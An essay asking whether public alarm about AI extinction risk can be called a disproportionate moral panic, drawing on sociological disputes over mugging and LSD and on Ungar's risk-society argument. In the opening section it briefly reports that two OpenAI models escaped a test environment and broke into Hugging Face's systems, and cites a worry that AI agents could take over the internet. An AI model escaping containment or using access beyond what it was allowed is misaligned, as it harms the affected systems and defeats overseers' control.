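# Can concern about unprecedented AI risks be judged disproportionate before outcomes arrive?

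## What it means to call alarm about AI disproportionate

Disproportionality is the gap between the size of a threat and the size of the concern or response it draws. Critics who call public alarm about advanced artificial intelligence a panic are claiming that the alarm exceeds the danger. Sociologists call widespread alarm about a supposed threat to society a moral panic when the alarm exceeds the actual threat. Since the 1980s they have argued over whether anyone can measure the excess. Measurement is hardest when the feared event has never happened, as with human extinction, the worst outcome that people fear from AI.

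In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) described "a full-blown moral panic about AI right now" and placed it in a series of scares that included electric lighting, automobiles, radio and the internet. He conceded, as later critics often do not, that new technologies have led to bad outcomes, so the existence of a panic does not show that there is nothing to worry about. He wrote that a panic "takes what may be a legitimate concern and inflates it", so on his account the dispute is about how large the concern should be.

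A week before Andreessen published, several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as nuclear war and pandemics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis.

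Since that statement, the alarm has moved further inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at publication (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers see "a real risk" that AI development will outrun human ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), which reprints the text, stresses that the signers want the means to slow down later and are not calling for a slowdown now. They had a recent incident in mind, described in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,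 and Meta* (2026). OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Neither text contains a probability, and "a real risk" could mean almost any probability. A critic who wants to show that the signers exaggerate must therefore first decide how much danger they are claiming.

The accusation has also become harsher. In September 2026 President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks has attributed the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Calling the alarm a hoax accuses people of deception, whereas calling it a panic accepts that they mean what they say. Proof of bad motives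 would not settle how large the danger is, since a person may warn of a real fire in order to sell extinguishers. Andreessen suspected many of the alarmed of self-interest but accepted that their arguments still needed an answer on the merits.

### Moral panic as sociologists use the term

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted to seaside disturbances by two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. His definition, which Garland (2008) quotes at length in *On the concept of moral panic*, describes a sequence of events. A condition, episode, person or group comes to be "defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and in time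 the perceived threat disappears, sinks from view or gets worse.

That sequence does not include a judgment that the reaction is too large. Garland adds one from the dictionary, which defines a panic as a sudden and excessive alarm. Stuart Hall and colleagues made the judgment explicit in 1978 when they called the official reaction to street robbery in England "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered". The phrase started a long dispute over the crime figures.

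Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into five criteria in 1994. Concern means some conduct or event makes people anxious. Hostility means they turn on a folk devil, the person or group they blame for the threat. Consensus means the negative reaction is broad and unified. Disproportionality means people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses. Volatility means the alarm appears suddenly and may disappear just as quickly.

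A researcher can check four of these five criteria without knowing how dangerous the feared thing is. Opinion surveys can measure concern and consensus, and counts of news stories over time can measure volatility. The fifth, disproportionality, requires an estimate of the threat itself, and it is the criterion that makes "panic" an accusation. Studies that apply panic theory to AI have had to consider that alarm about it meets the other four unevenly. Consensus, for example, looks weak when the president of the United States denounces the alarm. Garland thought that such divided reactions had become common and that they resembled culture wars more than the united disapproval Cohen described.

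A real threat can still give rise to a panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in the second edition of *Moral Panics*, give the example of methamphetamine, which does serious harm, though news reports went further and claimed that a single use brought "instant addiction". They list several things that alarmed people can exaggerate, including the number of victims, the cost to society and the inevitability of the steps from lesser harms to greater ones. The last applies directly to AI, because those who fear extinction usually reason from today's systems to more capable successors and then to a loss of human control. A sceptic can accept the starting point while doubting that the later steps must follow.

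Garland adds that "moral panic" is nearly always an outsider's label, which the people it describes would reject. An outsider who uses it therefore needs a separate estimate of the danger to compare with theirs. Andreessen's estimate was close to zero. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a program is not alive and has no goals. If he is right, nearly any amount of fear about AI takeover is too much, but his charge of moral panic loses its main support if he is wrong, regardless of the tone of newspaper coverage.

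### Belief, fear and response

"Disproportionate" can apply to three different things, and the word "panic" tends to run them together.

People who call alarm about AI disproportionate may be criticising a belief, because they think it sets the probability of harm too high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander has put the odds that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, cites Alexander's figures in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

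Fear and attention are harder to judge because neither has a unit that can be compared with a probability. It is unclear, for example, how many front pages a one-in-ten chance of extinction deserves. Comparing the concern that different risks receive is easier. Goode and Ben-Yehuda repeat the sociologist Barry Glassner's observation that "road rage" drew more public concern in the United States than drunk driving, though aggressive drivers killed a couple of dozen motorists a year and drink was a factor in roughly 16,000 deaths. Fear of AI is also spread very unevenly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a public that mostly sees AI as a cleverer search engine, while many of the people who build it worry that it could destroy humanity, so an average level of fear would describe neither group. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, the cognitive scientist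 Gary Marcus (2026) objects to where the attention goes. He argues that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that the constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

The response may also be excessive, whether it takes the form of laws, spending or a halt to development. Michael Lind (2026) mainly criticizes the response in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*. Lind holds that existing laws, with modifications, can deal with any threats from AI, and that new rules for AI as a whole wrongly treat a tool with many separate uses as a single technology. This argument about what governments should do leaves open whether Hubinger's 10 percent is too high, and someone who accepted that figure would probably want more than Lind offers. People who share much of the alarm also differ widely over the response. The July letter asks for tools, while an earlier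 open letter with more than 50,000 signers, which the Center for AI Safety described in its newsletter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until the public strongly supports building it and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely.

A person can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Imagine an engineer who is certain that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and signs "Pacing the Frontier" for that reason. If Marcus is right that the date is a fantasy, the engineer is far too confident and perhaps too afraid, but signing the letter may still be reasonable. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed it while stating, in a comment that Mowshowitz collected, that he did not know "whether or when it may be necessary" to slow development; he wanted a plan in case it was. Such a plan can be worth having even if the odds of catastrophe are much lower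 than the engineer believes. Refuting the engineer's prediction is therefore not enough to show that the letter's request was excessive.

### Judging beforehand and judging afterwards

Alarm can also be judged either before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, we can ask whether it fits the evidence people have. Afterwards, we can also ask whether the harm occurred. The answers to these two questions often differ. Someone who plays a round of Russian roulette has a five in six chance of surviving, but a friend who begs them not to play isn't overreacting, even if the player survives. Likewise, a wild guess was unjustified when it was made, even if it later comes true.

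The literature on panics does not always separate whether a fear was reasonable at the time from whether the feared event happened. Goode and Ben-Yehuda include the swine flu scare of 1976 among their opening examples of exaggerated fears. American officials expected a pandemic, and a quarter of the population received the vaccine before the government abandoned the programme as unnecessary. That verdict rests largely on the pandemic's failure to arrive. Whether officials overreacted in 1976 depends on what they knew about the virus then, how likely a pandemic was given that knowledge, and what harm waiting might have done.

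Anyone who calls alarm about AI disproportionate today is judging beforehand. Some of the warnings will face a test fairly soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 of a worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet. Extinction is different, because the later verdict can go only one way. If it never happens, people will be there to call the alarm excessive, and if it does happen, nobody will be there to call it justified. (Existential catastrophe, a wider term, covers extinction and also any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and some catastrophes of the latter sort would leave witnesses.)

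Andreessen complained that people who fear AI offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. It is reasonable to ask them for both. But a critic who thinks that no observation bears on the size of the danger also cannot show that the fear exceeds the danger.

### Frequency and credence

The size of such a danger can be stated as a probability, but "probability" has two senses that matter here. One is a frequency, which is how often something happens in a long run of similar cases. The figures for drunk driving rest on frequencies, since millions of people drive every day and officials count the deaths. The other is a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it can concern an event that will happen once or not at all. Pinker remarks that Alexander's odds of extinction are higher than those of Marco Rubio winning the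 Republican nomination in 2028. Both figures are credences, since each event can happen at most once. People who bet on the nomination can at least check how often early favourites won in the past.

An unprecedented risk is a possible harm of a kind that has never occurred, so there are no past cases to base a probability on. We have no record of earlier civilisations that built machines more capable than themselves, so we can't calculate how often they survived. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent can therefore only be a credence, or degree of belief.

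Some probabilities are still more defensible than others. The probabilities a person assigns must be consistent, so the chance of extinction within five years cannot exceed the chance within ten, and the chances that humanity will and will not survive the decade must add up to one. They should also change in response to relevant evidence. If a forecaster makes many predictions, others can check their calibration, meaning whether events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. About one in ten of the things given a 10 percent chance should happen. These constraints leave room for wide disagreement. A person who puts extinction at 0.1 percent and a person who puts it at 50 percent can both be fully consistent and responsive to evidence, and good calibration on elections or wars may not carry over to predictions about extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence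 Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, described the experts as divided between a chance of 2 to 20 percent and one above 90 percent.

A case that Garland recounts shows the contrast with ordinary moral panics. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet. He reversed his view after finding a great deal of it. He could check his claim because the material already existed. Nobody can check claims about AI extinction in that way, though evidence about some of the steps towards it has begun to appear. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence that a model can get out of a test environment and attack another company. How much we can infer from it about the later steps is a matter of judgement.

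Garland believed that sociologists could find a nearly solid basis for judgment when they measured conduct, damage "or even the size of a risk". For AI extinction, that basis can't be a count of past cases, and people who argue about disproportion appeal to different standards, often without saying so. Some look at how the alarm is spread, and take exaggeration and scapegoating as signs of excess. The frequency standard is based on how often comparable dangers, or comparable warnings, proved real. The expert-elicitation standard uses the probabilities that informed people give when asked systematically. The structural-argument standard concerns the premises and logic of the case for the risk. Andreessen used more than one of these standards in a single essay. His list of past technology scares appeals to frequency, and would carry some weight even if he were wrong about what machines can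 want. His claim that AI has no goals is an argument about structure, and its truth doesn't depend on how people reacted to earlier technologies such as electric light.

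## Measuring alarm against recorded harm: the disputes over mugging and LSD

Goode and Ben-Yehuda believed that a sociologist can determine whether alarm exceeds the danger. Critcher (2008) explains in *Moral Panic Analysis*, a survey of the field, that for them the whole concept of moral panic rests on disproportionality.

Concern and harm have no common unit, so researchers look for signs of excess that don't require converting one into the other. The plainest sign is a false number. In the early 1980s, campaigners in the United States claimed that 1.5 million children went missing each year, and two federal laws followed before journalists began to attack the figures in 1985. To show that such a number is exaggerated, a critic needs an independent count that uses the same definition. A child kidnapped by a stranger and a teenager who runs away for a night are both missing, so a critic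 who counts only kidnappings will find exaggeration regardless of what the campaigners meant by "missing".

Alarmed people may also invent a harm. People in several countries accused day-care workers of satanic ritual abuse, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda conclude that this abuse did not take place. Finding nothing is good evidence in that case, because ritual murder would leave bodies and missing children. The researcher needs a search thorough enough that it would probably have found the harm if it existed.

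Another sign is that one danger draws far more attention than another that does as much damage, as with road rage and drunk driving. The researcher then needs one measure of harm for both dangers, usually deaths, and one measure of attention, such as news stories or poll answers. The choice of denominator can change the result. Cars kill far more passengers per mile than airliners do, but a nervous flyer may care about the risk per trip, where the gap is smaller because a flight covers many more miles than a drive to work.

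Attention may also grow while the harm does not. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite another of Glassner's examples, violence in American schools, which declined year by year while the media encouraged a growing fear of it. To show such a mismatch, a researcher needs figures for both harm and attention over several years, with consistent definitions. Even good figures leave the cause of the decline uncertain, because frightened schools may hire guards, who may then reduce the violence.

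These tests make a strong case that disproportion is an empirical matter, because none of them requires a view about the correct amount of fear. If two dangers kill equally many people and one gets a hundred times the coverage, we know that coverage isn't proportional to deaths, even if we don't know how much coverage a death should get. Points History's *Meth and Moral Panics, Part Two*, which classifies the mistakes that panic scholars claim to find, adds errors of novelty, in which people mistake an old problem for a new one. These errors can be checked against newspaper archives. Critcher reports that Stanley Cohen considered assessing claims about social problems a core task of social science, and thought the difficulty of the task was no reason to abandon it.

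### Mugging in Britain

On 15 August 1972 someone stabbed an elderly widower, Arthur Hills, to death near Waterloo Station in London, apparently during a robbery. A police officer called it "a mugging gone wrong", and the *Daily Mirror* wrote of "a frightening new strain of crime". *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher and colleagues, 1978) traced the thirteen months of alarm that followed. Three years in custody became the normal sentence for a robbery involving some force, even for teenagers, and many judges admitted they had never sentenced so severely before. In March 1973 three boys from Handsworth, Birmingham, received sentences of twenty, ten and ten years for robbing and badly injuring a man on his way home from a pub. In a *Daily Mail* poll, 90 percent of respondents wanted tougher punishments.

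Hall and colleagues began by disputing the description of mugging as "new". Londoners had been just as frightened of "garrotting", or robbery by choking, in 1862. In December 1968 four youths kicked a Conservative MP in the face in Hyde Park and took £9 and a gold watch, and the *Mirror* reported the attack without calling it a mugging. Hall and colleagues give good evidence that only the label was new to British crime reporting.

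The best-known crime figure, which many newspapers carried in March 1973, was that London muggings had risen by 129 percent in four years. Hall and colleagues compared this with the 354 percent rise in recorded robberies from 1955 to 1965. Dividing each rise by the number of years, they got an average of 35 percent a year for the earlier robberies and 32 percent for the muggings. Robberies as a whole had risen by about 98 percent between 1965 and 1972, or 14 percent a year. Hall and colleagues concluded that the situation in 1972 was no worse than in the earlier decade and arguably slightly better, so the facts about crime could not explain the severity of the reaction.

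Waddington (1995), in *Mugging as a Moral Panic*, first published in 1986, objected that this reasoning confuses rates of change with increments of change. A rate of change is a percentage of the previous number, and an increment is the number added. When the starting number keeps growing, the percentage can fall while the number added each year rises.

Suppose a district had 100 robberies in 1955, and the number rose by the percentages that Hall and colleagues used. A rise of 354 percent brings it to 454 in 1965, an average increase of about 35 robberies a year. A further rise of 98 percent brings it to about 900 in 1972, an average increase of about 64 a year. The average yearly percentage increase has fallen by more than half, but the average yearly increase in the number of robberies has nearly doubled. Someone walking home through the district in 1972 has twice as many robberies to worry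 about as in 1965 and nine times as many as in 1955. It is hard to see how this person's situation could be "slightly better", and Waddington thought that the evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

The yearly averages are also flawed because they divide total growth by the number of years, ignoring that each year's growth builds on the last. Robberies grew to about four and a half times their 1955 level over ten years, which takes only 16 percent growth a year. At 35 percent a year, they would have reached about twenty times that level. Simple division overstates yearly growth more over ten years than over four, so it favored the comparison that Hall and colleagues wanted to make.

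| Recorded offences | Total rise | Yearly average by simple division | Compound yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robberies, 1955–65 | 354% | 35% | 16% |
| Robberies, 1965–72 | 98% | 14% | 10% |
| London muggings, 1968–72 | 129% | 32% | 23% |

Measured by compound growth, London muggings rose faster than robberies had in the earlier decade. The choice of decade also mattered, because almost any later period looks calm compared with a decade of unusually fast growth. Hall and colleagues mention a criticism by McDonald, who found that the increases are substantially smaller over the years 1948 to 1968. Hall and colleagues kept the shorter span because they were examining the simple statistics used to justify the reaction. That is a fair reason for using it to test the newspapers' claims, but a weaker one for using it to conclude that the situation was no worse.

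English law had no offence called mugging, and Hall and colleagues could not reproduce the 129 percent figure from any of the many combinations of official categories they tried. The police had apparently constructed it in 1973 by working back to 1968, when nobody was recording muggings under that name. Later police reports give a rough idea of the counts. The police recorded 1,977 muggings in London in 1975, and the yearly changes they published imply about 675 in 1968 and 1,545 in 1972. The number had more than doubled in those four years, but it was still small for a city of more than seven million people, at roughly one recorded mugging for every 5,000 Londoners in 1972.

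Waddington's second objection was that Hall and colleagues had no way to say how alarmed a city should be about 1,545 muggings. They had written that the media stressed rising numbers beyond what "a sober, realistic appraisal could sustain", but they gave no criterion for telling such an appraisal from a panic. Waddington explored the difficulty through racial attacks, presumably an awkward example for a sociologist who wants to deflate the fear of mugging but would hesitate to deflate the fear of racist violence. Garland similarly observes that one reads of very few cases in which sociologists have applied the term "moral panic" to a concern they seem to share.

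I think this second objection is the more serious of the two.

Better arithmetic can correct a growth rate but can't determine what sentence three boys deserve. Several narrower findings hold despite this limit. London's police chief, Sir Robert Mark, assumed that juries acquitted about half of the defendants who pleaded not guilty, but a study of one solicitors' firm's cases put the proportion at 31 percent. Home Office researchers found no deterrent effect of the Handsworth sentences on the number of reported robberies. One firm's clients are a limited sample, but findings like these can show that alarmed people held particular false beliefs. Judging the reaction "out of all proportion" also requires a standard for how people should react when their beliefs are true.

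### LSD in the United States

American alarm about LSD in the 1960s seems easier to judge, because it included biological claims that a laboratory could check. In 2002, however, Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders used the case to argue that sociologists should give up the concept of moral panic. They called disproportionality "so laden with ontological and methodological difficulties" that it was virtually useless as a guide, and they held that the reaction to LSD had been in proportion to the threat.

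Cornwell and Linders objected partly to the word "panic". Cohen had loosely compared moral panics with people's reactions to disasters. Cornwell and Linders replied that people seldom panic even in real disasters, and that the prohibition of LSD was nothing like a desperate rush from a burning building. According to Critcher's summary, they wanted sociologists to pay more attention to how the groups and organisations involved had interpreted the drug.

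Erich Goode (2008) answered them in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*. He quickly dismisses the burning building comparison, since nobody had claimed that a new drug threatens people the way a fire does. He mainly aims to show that concern about LSD can be measured against the drug's objective threat, and that the concern was too great for that threat.

The best evidence is the chromosome scare. In March 1967 the journal *Science* published a report by Maimon Cohen and two colleagues that LSD damaged chromosomes in human white blood cells. The news spread nationwide. Four years later *Science* published a detailed refutation by Dishotsky and colleagues, which received far less coverage. A harm that researchers could not substantiate had become widely accepted as fact, much as Goode and Ben-Yehuda's test for invented harms would predict.

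The chromosome claim was not refuted until 1971, however, and a person who worried about it in 1968 could cite a paper in a leading journal. The worry was not unreasonable at the time merely because the claim was false. Goode replies that the study was shoddy and that any responsible reporter could have learned this by telephoning an expert. If so, the flaws could already be seen in 1967, though more easily by journalists than by their readers. The silence after 1971 is better evidence of bias, because the correction was in print by then. The chromosome report also cannot have started the alarm, because in 1966, a year before it appeared, the chairman of New Jersey's drug study commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the Vietnam War.

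Goode's other main comparison is with alcohol. Drinking can cause hallucinations and delusions of invincibility, the effects that frightened people about LSD, and drinking in pregnancy can do irreparable harm to a fetus. Yet drinking caused no comparable outrage in the 1960s. By disproportion, Goode means that LSD drew more fear and control than other activities that were at least as harmful, not that LSD was harmless.

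The comparison shows that concern was not proportionate to harm, but not which reaction was wrong. Americans may have feared LSD too much or alcohol too little. Garland points out that Cohen himself later studied "denial", the failure to react to something that deserves a reaction, and 1960s attitudes to drink might be an example. The comparison also needs numbers that Goode does not supply. Far more people drank than took LSD, so alcohol could do much more damage in total while being safer for each user. A legislator deciding whether to permit a new drug might reasonably ask about the harm per user.

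A deeper difficulty is that people feared more than physical harm. Goode says that LSD was a moral panic because the concern exceeded the drug's "physical threat". Yet he also reports that most commentators at the time saw the drug as a threat to the middle-class work ethic, to morality and to a whole view of the world. Data on chromosomes and hospital admissions cannot measure that kind of threat. Goode can fairly say that it never materialised, since few users adopted the psychedelic creed, but whether the creed's spread would have been harmful is a question about values.

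Historians still disagree about why governments banned LSD. Sproul (2021), in *Don't Kill My Buzz, Man!*, argues that the same factors produced both a moral panic and harsh criminal laws, but that the panic did not cause the laws. Dolan (2026), in *New analysis shows ideology, not science, drove the global prohibition of psychedelics*, reports a study that gives political ideology the larger role worldwide. If Sproul is right, the public could have panicked while legislators acted for other reasons, so we would have to judge separately whether the fear and the law were disproportionate.

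### Can the critics have it both ways?

Goode also accuses his critics of contradicting themselves and says they must choose between two claims. One is that concern and threat are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for comparing them. The other is that concern about LSD was a rational response to a real danger.

Whether the charge succeeds depends on what "rational" means. If it means that the size of the reaction matched the size of the danger, Goode is right. Someone who says that proportion cannot be measured cannot then call a reaction proportionate, because that is as much a measurement as calling it disproportionate. By Goode's account, Cornwell and Linders did call the reaction proportional, which is inconsistent with their claim about measurement. A defender of alarm about AI is similarly inconsistent if they say that nobody can measure the risk but that the alarm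 is proportionate to it.

But a reaction can be rational without its size matching the harm. A parent who finds a child eating unfamiliar mushrooms has good reason to take them away and doesn't need to calculate a ratio of fear to harm first. Cornwell and Linders' remark that the ban on LSD was not a spur-of-the-moment decision fits this weaker sense of "rational", because it concerns how legislators reached the decision. They could also be arguing, without contradiction, that nobody can measure disproportion and that, even if somebody could, LSD would be a poor example of it.

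So the charge defeats the claim that the reaction was proportional, but not the claim that it was reasonable. It also does little to support Goode's own position, because a contradiction in the critics' argument would not show that anyone can measure disproportion. He still depends on the chromosome and alcohol examples to show that.

### Whose account of the harm?

Simon Watney, who wrote about British reactions to AIDS in *Policing Desire* (1987), rejected the idea of checking alarm against the facts. He argued that panic analysts always end by appealing to "the arbitration of 'the real'" (quoted in Points History), and he doubted that they had any such arbiter. As Garland explains the objection, the sociologist is only comparing the public's representation of a problem with the sociologist's own representation, and which one wins depends on power and interest.

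The mugging figures lend this some support. Hall and colleagues warn that police find more of an offence when they look for it, and that an anxious public reports more of it. Alarm can therefore raise the count that a sociologist hopes to measure it against. The police also changed how they classified offences. The Metropolitan Police listed bag-snatching and similar thefts among crimes of violence in their report for 1972, but a year later described them as thefts in which nobody threatens or injures the victim. Recorded muggings fell by a fifth in 1973, while other thefts from the person rose. Hall and colleagues wonder whether the police had begun to record similar incidents under a different heading, which would have made the crackdown look successful.

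Still, people can improve a bad count. A survey can ask victims about crimes they never reported, and a researcher can apply one definition to every year. The 1967 chromosome paper and its refutation were both representations in Watney's sense, but scientists had grounds, independent of who had more power, for preferring the refutation. Philip Jenkins gave up his view of online child pornography because of what he found. His change of view is hard to explain if analysts only ever measure the world against their own picture of it.

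Garland answers Watney by separating empirical questions, which he thinks investigators can settle with some objectivity, from moral ones, on which he accepts that people will go on judging differently. The mugging dispute involves both. How fast robberies grew is an empirical matter, and so is Waddington's first objection. Whether a robbery warrants twenty years in custody is a moral question that crime figures cannot settle, however good they are. Garland adds that every charge of excess relies on some idea of a well-judged response, which the people making the charge rarely state or defend. According to Critcher's summary, even Cohen, who wanted sociologists to keep assessing claims, conceded that nobody can calibrate the emotional power of a child's violent death.

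Garland's division leaves out uncertainty about future harm, a difficulty separate from values. In early 2002 a journalist asked Goode, Jenkins and the sociologist Joel Best about the American reaction to the attacks of 11 September. All three avoided calling it a moral panic, though they noted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland puts this down mainly to tact in the face of so much grief, but also to uncertainty, since nobody then knew how likely further attacks were. People feared those attacks, and a count of the September deaths could not show how likely they were. Books that applied the label began to appear a few years later, when fears had receded.

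The measurements that worked all concerned harms that were supposedly already happening and could be counted. Robberies were taking place, even if the police classified them badly. Scientists could examine the cells of people who had taken LSD, and investigators could look for the victims of the alleged satanic murders. Future harms cannot be counted yet, which is one reason the sociologist Sheldon Ungar distinguished such risks from moral panics. Goode's list of rhetorical clues to panic, such as talk of "plague" and "scourge", does not replace that count.

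## The view that alarm about future risks cannot be called disproportionate

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar thought that, for many modern dangers, the question of whether alarm is proportionate to harm does not arise. In 1999, discussing an attempt to join the study of moral panics to the idea of a "risk society", he objected that many of that society's issues concern the future and "hence obviate the question of disproportionality". He developed the contrast in a 2001 article, "Moral panic versus the risk society", which *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) summarises and criticises. If Ungar is right, critics are mistaken to call alarm about AI disproportionate, whatever the evidence about AI.

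To "obviate" a question is to make it unnecessary, so Ungar may have meant only that sociologists can study these issues without asking whether alarm is proportionate. Cavanagh reports a stronger view, that the question of proportion does not apply to risks at all.

### Risks without folk devils

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck introduced the idea of the risk society. As Mythen (2005) explains the idea in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, industrial societies once focused their politics on distributing goods such as healthcare, jobs and wealth, but now they also have to deal with "social bads" such as nuclear accidents and environmental damage, which threaten everyone.

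Blame is assigned differently in such cases. Suppose a nuclear plant leaks. The operator blames the agency that approved the design, the agency blames the ministry that cut its budget, and the ministry blames a contractor. Beck compared such blame to a hot potato, and Ungar wrote of "roulette dynamics". According to Cavanagh, it tends to end up with the routine practices of faceless organisations. No individual's misconduct explains the leak, and each organisation has the experts and lawyers to pass the blame along.

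Cohen's 2002 introduction to the third edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) discusses the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom white youths stabbed in London in 1993. An official inquiry found institutional racism in the police. Cohen thought that a full moral panic never developed, partly because a successful panic needs a soft target, and the police, unlike a folk devil, had the power to deny or play down their guilt.

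Ungar also argued that powerful people usually start moral panics, whereas ordinary citizens and campaign groups often raise the alarm about risks, leaving officials on the defensive. Critcher's summary of Ungar adds that the older panics were local and seemed to have workable remedies, while the newer anxieties are global and have no definitive solution.

The absence of a folk devil is a reason to doubt that an episode is a *moral* panic, but it doesn't show that the reaction was proportionate. Without hating anyone, a town could still overreact by fleeing from a harmless power station.

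Ungar's argument about proportion depends on the risks being in the future. Scholars of moral panic assume that exaggerated claims are about a real event, such as a fight on a beach. Beck describes a risk as a state between trust and disaster. Before the disaster there are only claims about it, and afterwards it is no longer a risk. Cavanagh separates two conclusions that this view combines. One is that nobody can know whether the claims are true, and the other is that there is nothing in the world for them to exaggerate.

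In her own case study, the line between panics and risks looks blurred. British newspapers of the late 1990s had an obvious folk devil in the paedophile lurking in internet chatrooms, but they also blamed service providers and foreign governments. They wrote predictions in the present tense, as in a 1997 headline about the internet "creating computer junkies". Cohen had already treated prediction as a normal part of moral panics. Londoners who read about a fatal mugging in 1972 were presumably afraid of the next one. If alarm cannot be judged disproportionate because it concerns the future, then neither can much of the alarm about mugging, and Ungar's contrast between panics and risks no longer holds.

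### Describing alarm without judging it

Other sociologists kept the term "moral panic" but tried to change what using it commits them to. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, treats panics as a form of moral regulation, in which one group tries to shape how others behave. Rohloff and Wright (2010), in *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, explain the idea with Hier's example of drinking. Campaigns urge people to drink responsibly, which makes sense to them because they have a vague idea of the drunk driver they must not become. Ordinarily, people manage their own risks with that figure in mind. In a panic, they identify the figure with particular people and act together against them.

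A researcher can trace this shift without deciding how dangerous drunk drivers are. Hier wanted no judgment of right or wrong, which makes his approach attractive for dangers that nobody can yet measure.

One of Hier's own examples shows what he gives up by leaving out the question of proportion even when there are figures that bear on it. In 1999 a court in British Columbia struck down the Canadian law against possessing child pornography, and news coverage turned to the danger of child abuse. Two researchers, Doyle and Lacombe, described a moral panic and stressed that child abuse had been declining for three decades. Hier sets the decline aside and asks how stories about one defendant grew into a demand for protection against a whole class of dangerous people. That is worth knowing, but a worried parent would also want to know about the decline. Rohloff and Wright complain that Hier's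 approach leaves no room for social criticism, and they cite a later objection by Critcher that it risks including almost any topic.

Rohloff and Wright would have researchers place an episode in its long history before asking whether the reaction was appropriate, so they deny that a moral panic is disproportionate by definition. They rely on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that Western Europeans had gradually acquired more self-restraint, foresight and realistic knowledge since the Middle Ages, with many reversals. On this view, a moral panic is a brief and partial reversal in which people identify less with the folk devils, treat them more cruelly and become more susceptible to wishful remedies.

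Amanda Rohloff took this approach to climate change, where the usual urge to debunk is weaker. In *The Idea of Moral Panic*, David, Rohloff and colleagues observe that some people would exclude climate change from panic research because they regard the concern as justified or even too weak. They add that we may not know whether to feel enraged or ashamed about it, which fits Ungar's account of blame that never settles. Elias's long view suits the subject because awareness of the problem and the habits expected of people have both developed over decades.

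But postponing a verdict helps only if the research can eventually supply one. A researcher can't work out how far the seas will rise from a history of how people came to worry about the climate, and must find that out elsewhere. The framework also already includes verdicts, because calling a remedy a wishful fantasy means saying that it would not work.

Cohen, by contrast, kept the judgment of proportion and proposed that some panics might be good. In his 2002 introduction he wrote that his own politics meant encouraging "something like moral panics" about mass atrocities and political suffering. He had come to worry about denial, in which he included saying that nothing happened, reinterpreting what happened, and justifying it. To overcome public indifference, he suggested recreating the conditions that had made the Mods and Rockers notorious, including exaggeration. David and colleagues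 report that he also saw environmental concerns, including climate change, as possible subjects for good panics.

Critcher considers a "good moral panic" an oxymoron because, in his view, a panic misrepresents its object and elites use it to reinforce their authority by scapegoating outsiders. Cohen could reply, correctly, that a deserved reaction may spread through the same headlines, speeches and symbols as an undeserved one. But if "panic" refers only to how a reaction spreads, calling a reaction a panic is no longer a criticism. Andreessen could call the alarm about AI a moral panic, and the people he was attacking could agree and still think their alarm was deserved.

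Cohen's plan is also awkward because a campaigner who exaggerates a massacre to make people care may produce about the right amount of concern, but that concern will rest on a false belief. David and colleagues also note Cohen's remark that today's moral entrepreneurs are "more like us", meaning educated liberals, which invites the suspicion that sociologists call a panic good when they share it.

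### If "excessive" goes, "complacent" goes too

Cohen saw that a sociologist who exposes over-reaction must also be willing to expose under-reaction. This counts against Ungar, because to call a reaction complacent is to say that it falls short of what the danger warrants, and someone who says that nobody can measure proportion cannot make that judgment. As in the dispute over LSD, they cannot call the reaction proportionate either.

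Ungar's argument therefore protects alarmed people much less than it seems to. Someone who signed "Pacing the Frontier" might use it to answer the charge of panic, but could not then say that governments are doing too little about AI. Climate campaigners who accepted it would likewise have to stop saying that the world is under-reacting to climate change. Most people who want to rebut the charge of panic also want to accuse others of complacency, and Ungar's view rules out both charges.

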